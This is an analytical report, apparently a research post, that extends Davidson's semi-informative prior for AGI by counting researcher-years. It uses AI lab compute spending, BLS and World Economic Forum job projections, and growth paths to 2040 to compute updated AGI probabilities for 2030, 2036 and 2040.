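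Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* projects that OpenAI will spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure and $262 billion on everything else from 2026 to 2030. With expected revenue of $840 billion, that leaves a shortfall of $278 billion.

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its computing budget for 2025. From there, spending would have to grow by about 64% a year to reach the five-year total of $856 billion. The February target would have required about 45%. Steady growth of 64% would bring the computing bill to $366 billion in 2030, more than the $350 billion of revenue OpenAI expects that year, so the company probably plans faster growth at first and slower growth later. Even under this optimistic plan, growth would slow from the tripling of 2026.

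How much of the money will pay for research is unclear. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* describes the total as capacity both to train and to run models, and a company that expects its revenue to grow tenfold will need far more computing for its customers. If the share for research falls, research computing will grow more slowly than the total.

Anthropic's commitments are contracts, and its prospectus names the suppliers and most of the amounts. Tom's Hardware puts the total at about $800 billion between 2026 and 2036, which includes its own estimates for deals the filing doesn't price. Reuters reports $518 billion of obligations. Much of the difference probably comes from capacity that Anthropic can cancel or has not firmly agreed to buy. For example, either side can end its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after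 early 2027. The contracts don't show how much of the computing is for research and how much is for customers either.

### Why total spending mixes people with computing

The equation from Jones that underlies Davidson's argument measures research effort in people. A forecaster who uses total spending as the measure treats a dollar of computing as equal to a dollar of salary. At a skilled wage of $108,000 a year, the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026 converts into about 110,000 effective researchers. According to thezvi, the company had about 5,300 employees in total at the end of September.

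The skilled wage is also the wrong price to use for computing. Wages rise over time, while the cost of a given amount of computing has fallen for decades. Dividing computing spending by the wage therefore counts it as researchers and understates the growth in computing purchased.

One could instead treat people and computing as separate inputs and give each a weight. The continuous growth rate of the combined input is then the weighted average of the inputs' continuous growth rates. If the number of researchers grows by 11% a year and their computing doubles each year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2025, the combined input grows by 18% a year when people have nine tenths of the weight and by 49% when the weights are equal.

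Economists often set such weights by each input's share of spending, which would give computing more than half the weight at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. But those shares depend on what laboratories choose to buy, and it is uncertain how well they match each input's contribution to progress towards AGI. The inputs are also becoming harder to separate. When Anthropic's staff use Claude to write code, part of the computing bill pays for work that programmers would otherwise do.

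The spending figures justify only a modest change to the growth rate in a prior that counts researcher-years. They make the bottom of the 6% to 20% range for recent years less likely, since even the lower official estimate is 11% after adjusting for wage growth. But that estimate still includes computing, so it does not justify raising the central value of 11%. The growth in computing fits better in Davidson's separate version of the prior, which counts increases in computation as trials. Using total spending as the measure of effort and then averaging the result with that version would count spending on computing twice.

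## How long the growth can last, and the doublings it would bring by 2040

The doubling formula requires a future growth rate, and published projections for AI-related jobs range from about 2% to 11% a year.

The lowest projections come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US agency that projects employment ten years ahead. FOX 5 DC's *Looking for a job?* reports that BLS, in its latest edition, expects the number of computer and information research scientists to grow by 21.8%, or 8,400 jobs, from 2025 to 2035. WOWO's *These Are the 10 Fastest-Growing Jobs in America Through 2035* gives the same figures. This growth averages 2.0% a year, but BLS does not project the years in between.

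The World Economic Forum expects much faster growth. Its *The Future of Jobs Report 2027*, published in December 2026, is based on a survey of more than 1,500 large employers in 55 economies. These employers expect AI and machine learning specialists to be among the fastest-growing roles. People Matters' *217 million jobs to be created, 128 million displaced by 2032* puts that growth at 38% by 2032, or 6.7% a year over the five years from 2027.

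In his own forecast, Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4% a year after that. The 11% continues the recent trend, and the 4% is the average growth of American research and development over the previous 80 years.

| Projection | Group | Period | Total growth | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, two editions ago (R&D World) | US computer and information research scientists | 2023–33 | 26% | 2.3% |
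| BLS, previous edition | The same | 2024–34 | 19.7% | 1.8% |
| BLS, latest edition (FOX 5 DC) | The same | 2025–35 | 21.8% | 2.0% |
| BLS, latest edition (FOX 5 DC) | US data scientists | 2025–35 | 34.6% | 3.0% |
| World Economic Forum (People Matters) | AI and machine learning specialists worldwide | 2027–32 | 38% | 6.7% |
| Davidson | AI researchers worldwide | To 2036 | – | 11% |
| Davidson | The same | After 2036 | – | 4% |

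The 26% in the first row comes from the trade magazine R&D World, and the 19.7% from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026).

### Why the projections differ

Most of the gap between the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the others comes from whom they count. BLS's *Computer and Information Research Scientists* describes an occupation with 40,300 jobs in 2024, less than a tenth of the 519,000 AI developers that CSET counted in the United States in 2026. It includes people who design programming languages or computer hardware. The federal government employs 29% of people in the occupation, and software publishers employ 6%, or about 2,400 people. Anthropic alone had more than twice that many employees in September 2026, though many of them do no research. So most technical staff at AI laboratories must be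 counted under other occupations, such as software developer or data scientist.

The large federal share also holds the projection down. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), federal employment falls by 3.4% between 2025 and 2035. If federal research scientists follow that trend, jobs in the rest of the occupation would have to grow by about 32% to produce the overall 21.8%. That is 2.8% a year, still far below 11%.

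Small changes in the BLS growth rate mean little. The previous edition projected that the occupation would grow from 40,300 jobs in 2024 to 48,300 in 2034. The latest edition projects an increase of 8,400 jobs, or 21.8%, which implies growth from about 38,500 jobs in 2025 to about 46,900 in 2035. The growth rate is higher than in the previous edition, but the workforce at the end is smaller.

BLS also tends to expect a booming occupation to grow much more slowly than it just has. The same calculation for data scientists implies about 246,000 jobs in 2024 and 276,000 in 2025, a 12% rise, close to the measured growth of AI research. Some of the rise may come from revisions to the data. BLS expects growth of only 3.0% a year from then on. This may be right, since few occupations grow by 12% a year for a decade, but it would mean an abrupt slowdown.

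The World Economic Forum's figure covers a group closer to the right one, although an "AI specialist" at an insurance company may only install systems that others have built. According to the Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), employers state which roles they expect to grow or decline within their own organisations over the next five years, and the Forum combines the answers with international employment data to estimate numbers of jobs. The survey misses companies that do not exist yet, which matters in a young field because new companies, such as Anthropic, founded in 2021, can account for much of the growth. The answers are also hopes more than commitments. Employers in the 2027 edition rank AI skills among the hardest to hire for, so some of them will probably not find the specialists they want.

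Of the three rates, only Davidson's 11% describes AI researchers rather than a related occupation. But it extrapolates past growth without accounting for where the additional researchers would come from or who would pay them, so its plausibility depends on how far the field is from its limits.

### What steady growth adds up to

Projecting a growth rate out to 2040 is a quick test of whether it is realistic. Over the fourteen years from 2026, a workforce growing at 4.3% a year, Davidson's rate for a typical research field, would become 1.8 times as large. At 11% a year it would become 4.3 times as large, and at 21%, the growth rate of conference attendance in the 2010s, 14 times as large.

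If CSET's count grew at these rates, the United States would have about 0.9 million, 2.2 million or 7.5 million AI developers in 2040. The BLS figures imply that the country had about 1.7 million software developers in 2024. BLS expects total employment to reach 176.2 million in 2035, so 7.5 million AI developers would hold more than 4% of all American jobs, compared with about 0.3% now.

Growth of 21% a year already looks hard to sustain by 2035. It would add about 2.4 million AI developers between 2025 and 2035, equivalent to 40% of the 5.9 million jobs that BLS expects the whole American economy to add over that period. Growth of 11% a year would add about 0.8 million, or 14%. The increase could be larger than this comparison suggests if people move into AI development from other jobs, but 40% would be a very large shift.

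CSET counted developers, so these totals only illustrate the scale. The smaller group of researchers could grow quickly for some time by recruiting from these developers.

### Training new researchers

A growing field has to replace the people who leave as well as fill new positions. In its 2024–34 projection, BLS expects about 3,200 openings a year for computer and information research scientists, but only about 790 of those are new jobs. The other 2,400 or so come from people retiring or changing occupation, who make up between 5% and 6% of the workforce each year.

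If 5.5% of AI developers leave each year, an American workforce of 519,000 needs about 86,000 recruits in the first year to grow by 11%, and about 138,000 to grow by 21%. In 2040, sustained growth of 11% a year would require about 330,000 recruits, and sustained growth of 21% would require about 1.6 million. Employers posted 331,445 AI development jobs in 2025, far more than 86,000, but someone who already works in AI can fill a posting, and employers may advertise the same position more than once.

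New doctorates can fill only a small part of this demand. Even 5,000 American computer science doctorates a year, all going into AI, would provide about 6% of the 86,000 recruits. Most AI developers do not need a doctorate. BLS lists a master's degree, which takes two to three years after a first degree, as the usual entry requirement for research scientists. The supply of doctorates limits the growth of a narrower group, the people who can choose research problems and lead projects, and nobody has a good count of them.

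The length of training also limits growth. If every new researcher needs five years of doctoral study and nobody leaves the field, everyone who will join over the next five years must already be studying. A field growing by 4.3% a year then needs about 0.23 students for every working researcher, compared with 0.69 at 11% growth and 1.59 at 21%. If only one researcher in five worked at a university and supervised students, each supervisor would have about three students at 11% growth and eight at 21%. A few well-funded professors can supervise eight students, but the average across a whole field could not be that high.

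If training takes two years instead of five, the field needs only 0.23 students per researcher at 11% growth and 0.46 at 21%. A field can therefore grow faster by training newcomers for less time, as long as they can still do useful research. Davidson's measure ignores experience, so it would not show any loss from the shorter training.

High pay in industry makes the supervision problem worse. In May 2024, the median computer and information research scientist earned $237,990 at a software publisher and $85,290 at a state university. Universities that lose staff to companies can train fewer students, which reduces the field's supply of future researchers even though the companies gain researchers immediately. Companies also train people, which offsets part of the loss.

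Doctoral programmes also respond too slowly to affect the next few years. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027 finishes in 2032. Nearly all the growth up to 2030 has to come from people already in training or already working in another field.

### Recruiting from other fields

Neighbouring occupations are large enough to supply 11% growth for a while. The 86,000 recruits needed in the first year would equal about 5% of American software developers, and the 138,000 needed for 21% growth would equal about 8%. Some of these developers already build AI systems and are in CSET's count, so the pool of potential recruits is smaller than these percentages suggest. Physicists and mathematicians, who have long moved into machine learning, add to that pool.

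Some programmers will have a strong reason to change jobs, since employers in the World Economic Forum's survey expect the number of web developers to fall by 22% by 2032 and the number of software testers by 16%. According to IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026), both groups have skills close to those of fast-growing roles such as full-stack engineer, but these roles are very different from AI research. A tester who learns to maintain a company's chatbot joins the AI workforce in a broad sense but doesn't add to the number of researcher-years spent on AI research.

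Besides a shortage of people, weaker demand from employers could slow recruitment. Buntz (2025), in *Here’s what the 2025 R&D job market actually looks like*, described the market for AI and data jobs as large but cooling, even while AI research was booming. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 24% of employers expect their use of programming skills to fall by 2032. If AI tools let each researcher run more experiments, a laboratory could hire more people, because each is worth more, or use fewer people to do the same work. It isn't yet clear from the evidence which effect is larger for research staff.

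### Migration

Migration used to supply the United States with many of its AI researchers, but Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year alone. These figures imply that arrivals had fallen by about 45% before that year, so about half of the total decline is recent.

This makes 11% growth harder for the United States than for the world. Davidson's prior depends on the worldwide total, which does not change when a researcher stays in Bangalore instead of moving to San Francisco. She may achieve less in Bangalore if she has less computing power and fewer experienced colleagues, but she still adds a full researcher-year to the total.

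Restrictions on migration reduce the worldwide total when people can only become researchers by moving. A student whose own country has few doctoral places may go into ordinary software work if an American university can't admit her. This effect builds up slowly, over the length of a degree, and universities elsewhere can offset it by expanding, most obviously in China, which already produces more AI publications than the United States. Migration policy is therefore a reason to expect slower growth in American headcounts, but a much weaker reason to lower a worldwide forecast.

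### AI's share of all research

No field can outgrow the rest of science forever, because it would eventually employ every researcher. If the number of researchers in all fields grows by 4.3% a year, 11% annual growth in AI multiplies the field's share of research by 2.4 between 2026 and 2040, and 21% annual growth multiplies it by 8.

AI accounted for about 5% of what American businesses spent on research in 2022. If 5% of the world's researchers also worked on AI in 2026, that share would reach about 12% in 2040 if their number grew 11% a year, and 40% if it grew 21% a year. All researchers would be working on AI after about 48 years at the slower rate and about 20 years at the faster one. Growth must slow well before then, since medicine, agriculture and physics will continue to need people. With a starting share of 10%, the slower rate would bring AI to about 24% by 2040 and the faster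 rate to 80%, which is hard to imagine.

The boundary of the field is flexible, though. A chemist who spends most of her time training models to predict how molecules behave may count as an AI researcher in one survey and as a chemist in another. Such relabelling could raise AI's measured share a lot with little change in how much work goes into AI itself, so forecasters should discount growth that comes from it.

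This limit supports the general form of Davidson's assumption, that fast growth is followed by growth at about the rate of research as a whole, but it gives no reason to place the change in 2036. At 11% a year, AI's share would rise only from 5% to about 9% by then, so the field would still have room to grow.

### Paying for them

Wages alone would not stop 11% growth. At the median American computer worker's wage of $105,990 in May 2024, CSET's 519,000 AI developers cost about $55 billion a year. If wages stayed constant, the 2.2 million developers that 11% growth would bring by 2040 would cost about $237 billion a year. Faster growth, to 7.5 million developers, would raise that to about $793 billion, more than the $722 billion American businesses spent on research of every kind in 2023.

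These developers would also need computing. If computing took 55% of their employers' AI budgets, the same share as in OpenAI's research budget in 2025, the totals would be about $530 billion and $1.8 trillion. That share is probably too high, because an engineer who adapts existing models for a bank needs far less computing than a scientist who trains new ones. But $105,990 is much too low a wage for that scientist, and pay would also rise if employers competed for too few people.

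Up to 2030, a sudden loss of confidence among investors and lenders is more likely to limit growth than a gradual shortage of money. OpenAI expects its revenue to cover only about three quarters of its costs from 2026 to 2030, so it must raise or borrow the rest. If such funding stopped, laboratories would cut jobs, and smaller ones might close. Some of their researchers would find work at universities or at companies that pay for AI research out of profits, such as Google, so the worldwide workforce would shrink by less than the reported job cuts.

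### Four paths to 2040

These limits make some growth rates more plausible than others, but none of them gives a single number. It is more useful to compare four simple paths, each with a constant growth rate from the end of 2026 and a history of 11% growth before that:

- No growth, in which the field replaces those who leave but adds nobody.
- Growth of 4.3% a year, as in a typical research field.
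- Growth of 11% a year, which continues the long-run trend.
- Growth of 21% a year, the rate of the conference boom.

All four count human researchers only and leave out any research that AI systems do themselves.

With past growth of 11% a year, the current year's work is about 10.4% of all research so far. The doubling formula then gives the results below, which were calculated for this report and not taken from a published forecast.

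| Growth from the end of 2026 | Doublings by end of 2030 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2040 | Workforce in 2040, compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.30 | 1.0 times |
| 4.3% a year | 0.54 | 1.20 | 1.58 | 1.8 times |
| 11% a year | 0.60 | 1.51 | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| 21% a year | 0.70 | 2.05 | 3.06 | 14.4 times |

On the path with no growth, for example, each year adds 10.4% of the 2026 total. After ten years the field has added 104%, so cumulative effort is 2.04 times the 2026 total, or 1.03 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 2.04).

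At the end of 2030, a field growing 21% a year has more than twice as many researchers as one that does not grow, but its cumulative research effort is only 15% higher. The new researchers' few years of work add little to the decades already in the total. In 2027, the first year, the growing field does about 10% more research, which raises cumulative effort by only 1%. The researchers added in 2029 and 2030 have even less time to contribute.

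By 2040, cumulative effort on the fastest path is 3.4 times what it is on the path with no growth, a difference of almost 1.8 doublings. The date of the first doubling varies by only about four years. It comes in the middle of 2032 at 21% growth, in the summer of 2033 at 11%, around the start of 2035 at 4.3%, and in the summer of 2036 with no growth.

Because of the same delay, Davidson's assumption that growth slows after 2036 barely affects a forecast for 2040. If the workforce grows by 11% a year until the end of 2036 and by 4% a year after that, the total by 2040 is 2.04 doublings, compared with 2.11 if growth never slows. An earlier slowdown matters more. If growth falls from 11% to 4.3% a year at the end of 2030, the total is 1.38 doublings by 2036 and 1.80 by 2040.

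### Which paths are most likely

The evidence favours average growth of between 4.3% and 11% a year over the whole period, probably starting near the top of that range and slowing in the 2030s. The recent measurements centre on 11%, and there are enough software developers and other scientists to recruit from to continue at that rate for several years. After that, the rate becomes harder to sustain, because each year's growth requires more recruits and the training of researchers is slow to expand. The World Economic Forum's 6.7% falls inside the range and would produce 0.56 doublings by 2030, 1.30 by 2036 and 1.76 by 2040, close to the path that slows after 2030.

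Growth of 21% a year until 2040 is very unlikely. It would require the field of AI to take in a large part of the world's research workforce, and universities to train students several times faster than they probably can. A few years at that rate are possible, since attendance at the largest AI conference grew nearly as fast between 2022 and 2025. But if growth then slowed, the extra researchers would make little difference by 2030 and a moderate one by 2040.

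Zero growth is more plausible than 21%, but it is still not the best guess. Even BLS, which covers a narrow occupation with many government jobs, expects an increase. Growth could stop if funding collapsed, or if laboratories began to use AI systems in place of new staff. In the second case, headcount would become a poor measure of research effort, so the low number of doublings would be misleading.

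A reasonable range is therefore 1.2 to 1.5 doublings by the end of 2036 and 1.6 to 2.1 by the end of 2040. The two middle paths give similar results for 2030, at 0.54 and 0.60 doublings.

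## Why counting effort gives a higher near-term probability than counting years

Counting research effort instead of years raises Davidson's estimate of the probability of AGI between 2020 and 2036 from 4.2% to 7.9%, because AI research has grown faster than research in general.

### The formula for calendar years

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, a forecaster in effect starts with 300 imaginary years, one of which succeeded and 299 of which failed. After n real years without AGI, the chance that the next year also fails is (299 + n)/(300 + n). The chance for the year after that is (300 + n)/(301 + n), and so on. Over T years the fractions cancel as they do in Laplace's rule, which leaves (299 + n)/(299 + n + T) as the chance that every year fails. Therefore:

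Chance of AGI in the next T years = T/(299 + n + T)

By the end of 2020 the field had failed to build AGI for 64 years, and the end of 2036 was 16 years away. With 299 imaginary failures added to those 64 years, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule differs only in adding one imaginary failure instead of 299, which gives 16/81, or about 20%.

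Real and imaginary failures have the same effect. Someone who started at 1/300 and then saw 64 failures gives the next year a chance of 1/364, as does someone who starts at 1/364 and has seen none. If the failures continue, both will lower their estimates at the same rate.

To count effort instead of time, a forecaster needs to know how many 1% increases in cumulative effort correspond to one of the 299 imaginary years.

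### The reference growth rate

The historical cases behind the figure of 1/300 show how many years ambitious projects took, but not how many researcher-years went into them. Davidson suggests that someone could collect that information and use it to set a first-trial probability for effort directly. As a shortcut, he asked at what growth rate the two priors should agree.

His answer is the growth rate of a typical research field. If 1/300 is a fair estimate for such a field, counting effort instead of years should leave its forecast unchanged. The forecast for AI should rise only if AI research grows faster than the typical rate, and should fall if it grows more slowly.

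He sets this reference growth rate at 4.3% a year, which is Bloom and colleagues' figure for the average growth in the number of effective researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. AI research would have grown at this rate if it had remained a constant share of American research.

Ideally, the reference rate would be the average for the fields that led to the estimate of 1/300, but Davidson did not have those data. An average for all research also depends mostly on the largest fields. In his example, a few big fields growing by 1% a year and many small ones growing by 8% could together produce 4.3%. A field picked at random would then probably be growing by 8%. He accepts that one could argue for a rate above 4.3%.

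The two figures are also hard to compare because the 4.3% comes from spending, while the 11% for AI comes from counting papers. Official American spending figures for AI in 2022 implied growth of 11% or 23% in effective researchers. Using spending for both might therefore put AI further ahead of other fields, but one year of survey data is weak evidence for that.

The method can also count fast growth twice. If the successful technologies Davidson looked at came mostly from fast-growing fields, their short completion times would already reflect that growth, and raising the probability for AI because its field is growing fast would count it again. In the extreme case where those fields had grown by 11% a year, the right reference rate would be 11% and the effort-based estimate would be 4.2%, the same as for calendar years. Davidson says he tried to avoid double counting when he chose 1/300,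 and that people who had fast growth in mind when they chose their own figure should give more weight to the calendar-year prior.

### From 4.3% growth to 11%

A field that has long grown by 4.3% a year completes about 4.2 trials each year, where a trial is a 1% increase (ln 1.043/ln 1.01). For the two priors to agree about this field, the 299 imaginary failed years must count as about 1,265 imaginary failed trials. The chance that the first 1% increase produces AGI is therefore about 1/1,266.

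With growth of 11%, each year contains about 10.5 trials, or 2.5 times as many. This gives 671 failures from 1956 to the end of 2020, and the sixteen years to 2036 add 168 new trials. The resulting probability is 168/(1,265 + 671 + 168), or 8.0%. Davidson's table lists 7.9%, a negligible difference.

The calculation may be easier to follow in years of typical research. At 11% growth, the 64 years of AI research up to 2020 contain as many trials as 159 years of research in a typical field, and the next 16 years contain as many as 40. For a field that has failed for 159 years, the calendar-year probability of success in the next 40 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), which is again 8.0%.

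Davidson repeated the calculation for the range of growth rates he found in his data. The last column of the table shows his results, and the formula above gives the numbers of trials.

| Growth of AI research a year | 1% trials a year | Failed trials, 1956–2020 | New trials, 2021–2036 | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.0 | 190 | 48 | 3.2% |
| 7% | 6.8 | 435 | 109 | 6.0% |
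| 11% | 10.5 | 671 | 168 | 7.9% |
| 16% | 14.9 | 955 | 239 | 9.7% |
| 21% | 19.2 | 1,226 | 307 | 11% |

The calendar-year figure is 4.2% in every row, because that prior ignores growth.

The 7.9% counts only researcher-years, whereas Davidson's overall estimate for 2036, also about 8%, combines several priors. Epoch AI lists the central results of these priors as 4% for calendar years, 8% for researcher-years and 15% for computation. The average is close to the researcher-year result because the other two lie on either side of it.

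### More trials ahead, but more failures behind

Growth of 11% multiplies the number of trials by 2.5 but the probability by only 1.9, because the past also contains more trials, all of which failed.

| AGI between 2020 and 2036 | Calendar years | Effort, at 11% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the failures since 1956 | 5.1% | 11.7% |
| Counting them | 4.2% | 8.0% |

The failure to develop AGI through 2020 lowers the calendar-year estimate by about a sixth and the effort-based estimate by about a third. In 1956, a forecaster who counted years would have given AGI an 18% chance of arriving by the end of 2020. A forecaster who counted effort, and knew how fast the field would grow, would have given it a 35% chance. AGI's absence should surprise the second forecaster more, so she has to lower her estimate further.

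How much the failures matter depends on how many there are compared with the 1,265 imaginary ones. At 3% growth there are only 190, and they make little difference. At 21% there are almost as many real failures as imaginary ones, which is why going from 11% growth to 21% adds only about three percentage points to the forecast. (A forecaster with a lower first-trial probability has more imaginary failures, so for her the increase from faster growth is closer to the full factor of 2.5.)

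This also puts a ceiling on the estimate. If the field grows at the same rate before and after 2020, then 16/80, or 20%, of the trials between 1956 and 2036 come after 2020, whatever the rate is. When growth is very fast, the imaginary failures become negligible compared with the number of trials, and the probability approaches 20% without exceeding it. Laplace's rule, which starts with a single imaginary failure, gives almost the same answer.

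No realistic growth rate brings the probability close to the ceiling. A probability of 10% requires growth of about 17% a year, and a probability of 15% requires about 60% a year. If there had been ten researchers in 1956 and their number had grown by 60% a year, it would have exceeded the world's population by about the year 2000.

The ceiling doesn't apply if growth speeds up, because faster growth then adds future trials without adding past ones. Even so, a moderate acceleration changes the probability little. If AI research had grown by 7% a year until 2020 and by 11% after that, the formula would give 7.3% for 2036, compared with 6.0% for 7% throughout and 8.0% for 11% throughout. Davidson remarks in a footnote that slower growth in the past would not change his results by much. A field that grew slowly has fewer past failures, but its current workforce is also small relative to its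 total past effort, so faster growth takes years to produce many new trials.

Counting effort can also lower a forecast. In the first row of the main table, where AI research grows by only 3% a year, the forecast is 3.2%, one percentage point below the calendar-year figure, because each year in a field growing that slowly contains fewer trials than a year of typical research.

The effect is much stronger in a field that people have abandoned. Davidson discusses the attempt to turn lead into gold by alchemy, which very few people still pursue. A forecaster who counts calendar years has to treat another year of neglect as a full trial. One who counts effort gives the few remaining alchemists almost no chance, because they add almost nothing to centuries of earlier work. I find this a better argument for counting effort than any of the numbers for AI, because it does not depend on the exact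 reference rate.

### The same result in doublings

At the reference rate of 4.3%, a doubling of cumulative effort takes about 16.5 years. The 299 imaginary years therefore contain 18.2 doublings, and the formula becomes:

Chance of AGI in the next d doublings = d/(18.2 + D + d)

Here D is the number of doublings since 1956 that have passed without AGI. The growth rate affects the formula only through the number of doublings that have passed and the number that will follow, so people who disagree about the size or growth of the workforce can put their own numbers into the same fraction.

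The first doubling after the start of the field has a 1/19.2 chance of producing AGI, or about 5%. Davidson puts it at about 6%. He may have multiplied the first-trial probability by the roughly seventy trials in a doubling, which gives a higher figure, 5.5%, because it ignores the small drop in the estimate after each failure.

If the field has grown by 11% a year since 1956, it will have doubled about 10.5 times by the end of 2026. The next doubling then has a 1/(18.2 + 10.5 + 1), or 3.4%, chance of producing AGI. The failure to produce AGI since 1956 has lowered this estimate by about a third.

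Adding more research raises the probability slowly. Here is what the formula gives for three large increases in cumulative effort, starting from its level at the end of 2026:

| Increase in cumulative effort | Doublings | Chance of AGI along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 10% |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 19% |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 26% |

The first tenfold increase adds ten percentage points, the second nine and the third seven. After the third, AI research would have received a thousand times as much work as it had by 2026, and the forecaster would still put the probability that AGI had arrived below 50%.

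If every researcher-year had the same chance of success, a field growing by 11% a year would each year add trials equal to 11% of all the failures so far. Once the real failures far outnumbered the imaginary ones, the chance of success in the next year would settle at 0.11/1.11, or about 9.9%, and stay there while the growth continued. Davidson objects that after a thousand years of growing effort and constant failure, a forecaster using this method would be as confident of success in the following year as she had ever been. If she instead counts each 1% increase as a trial, her estimate keeps falling, although slowly. At 11% growth, the chance of AGI in the next year falls from 0.54% for 2021 to 0.52% for 2027.

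### Updating to the end of 2026

Davidson counted failures up to 2020. Updating his calculation means adding six more years of failure, assuming AGI does not exist by the end of 2026. Some people think the best current systems already qualify as AGI, and if they are right, the forecasts below do not apply.

If we count calendar years, the number of failures rises from 64 to 70 and the time left until the end of 2036 falls from sixteen years to ten. The chance of AGI by then is 10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or 2.6%.

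The denominator is still 379, as in the original calculation of 16/379, because the six years since 2020 have moved from the trials ahead to the failures behind. For a fixed deadline, the probability therefore falls in a straight line as time passes and reaches zero at the deadline. The effort-based prior falls in the same way if growth is steady. At 11% growth, its estimate for 2036 drops from 8.0% to 5.0%.

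Nearly all of this drop comes from having less time left. The additional failures barely change the chance of AGI arriving within the next ten years. Under the calendar-year prior, that chance falls from 2.7% in 2020 to 2.6% in 2026. Under the effort-based prior with 11% growth, it falls from 5.1% to 5.0%.

The last input to the effort-based prior is the number of doublings after 2026. The table below uses the four growth paths to 2040 from the previous section, all of which assume growth of 11% a year up to 2026. For example, continued growth of 11% a year brings 1.51 doublings by the end of 2036, which gives a probability of 1.51/(18.2 + 10.5 + 1.51), or 5.0%.

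| Probability of AGI, if there is none by the end of 2026 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-year prior | 1.1% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Effort-based prior, no growth after 2026 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Effort-based prior, 4.3% a year | 1.8% | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| Effort-based prior, 11% a year | 2.1% | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| Effort-based prior, 21% a year | 2.4% | 6.7% | 9.6% |

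These are new calculations using Davidson's settings, and he did not publish them. He considers precision beyond one significant figure meaningless. The decimals are included only to show the differences between the rows.

The effort-based figures are higher than the calendar-year ones on every path, even if the field stops growing at the end of 2026. In 2027 the current workforce alone adds more than 10% to cumulative effort, while a typical field adds about 4%. For the same reason, growth at the reference rate from 2027 still leaves the forecast above the calendar-year figure. The two priors agree only for a field that has grown at the reference rate since it began.

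The probability of AGI by 2030 is only 0.7 percentage points higher on the fastest growth path than on the path with no growth. By 2040, the difference is more than five points.

The two middle paths, which mark the likely range of growth, imply a 4.0% to 5.0% probability of AGI by the end of 2036, which is 1.5 to 1.9 times the calendar-year figure. By the end of 2040, the probability is 5.2% to 6.8%.

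### Giving weight to both priors

Someone who can't decide between the two priors can average them. The effort-based prior uses more information about what has gone into AI research, but it also depends on more speculative steps, such as choosing a reference rate. Davidson found these considerations about equally persuasive and initially gave the two priors equal weight.

The weights should change as evidence comes in. Davidson explains this with a button whose behaviour depends on a coin toss. Each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound if the coin landed heads, compared with 1% if it landed tails. Someone who presses the button once and hears nothing should, by Bayes' theorem, lower their probability of heads from 50% to about 17%. Davidson also shows that someone who refuses to change the weights will answer the same question differently depending on how it is asked, and could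 lose money on a series of bets as a result.

The 64 years without AGI only slightly favor the calendar-year prior over the effort-based prior. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 was 82% under the calendar-year prior and 65% under the effort-based prior with 11% growth. In Davidson's calculation, the weight on the effort-based prior therefore falls from 50% to 44%. This lowers the combined probability of AGI by 2036 from 6.1% to 5.9%.

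By the end of 2026, the corresponding chances of no AGI are 81% and 63%, and the weight on the effort-based prior is still about 44%. If 11% growth continues, the combined probability of AGI is 1.5% by the end of 2030, 3.7% by 2036 and 5.1% by 2040. These figures are also new calculations using Davidson's settings.

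## What happens to the yearly probability when growth slows

If the number of AI researchers stopped growing at the end of 2026, the yearly probability of AGI under the effort-based prior would fall by about half, from 0.50% in 2027 to 0.24% in 2037. It would fall even though each doubling of cumulative effort would have almost the same chance of producing AGI as the one before.

The yearly probability is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier. It is roughly the chance of success per doubling multiplied by the number of doublings the field completes that year. At 11% growth, the field completes about 0.15 of a doubling in 2027. The next full doubling has a 3.4% chance of success, so the chance for the year is about 0.15 × 3.4%, or 0.5%.

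### After the workforce stops growing

A constant workforce does the same amount of research every year, but that amount becomes a smaller share of the cumulative total. On the no-growth path, the field adds 10.4% to its cumulative effort in 2027 (0.143 doublings) and only 5.4% in 2036 (0.076 doublings). The chance of success for a full doubling only falls from 3.4% to 3.3%, so almost all of the fall in the yearly probability comes from slower growth in cumulative effort.

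The table gives the yearly probability on several growth paths, all of which assume 11% growth up to the end of 2026. These are new calculations using Davidson's settings, as were the earlier updates to 2026.

| Growth of the workforce after 2026 | 2027 | 2030 | 2036 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 0.38% | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.14% |
| 4.3% a year | 0.51% | 0.43% | 0.34% | 0.30% | 0.25% |
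| 11% to 2030, then 4.3% | 0.52% | 0.51% | 0.38% | 0.33% | 0.26% |
| 11% to 2036, then 4% | 0.52% | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.40% | 0.28% |
| 11% throughout | 0.52% | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.49% | 0.47% |
| Calendar-year prior, for comparison | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0.25% |

Without growth, the effort-based figure drops below the calendar-year figure in 2036 and is little more than half of it by 2050. If growth continues at 11%, the yearly probability falls only because failures accumulate, and it takes more than twenty years to fall by a tenth.

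A slowdown in growth also takes time to affect the yearly probability. When growth drops from 11% to 4.3% at the end of 2030, the probability only falls from 0.51% in 2030 to 0.50% in 2031, because the field keeps the large workforce it has already built. It falls further in later years because the workforce now grows slowly while the total research effort to date is still rising quickly.

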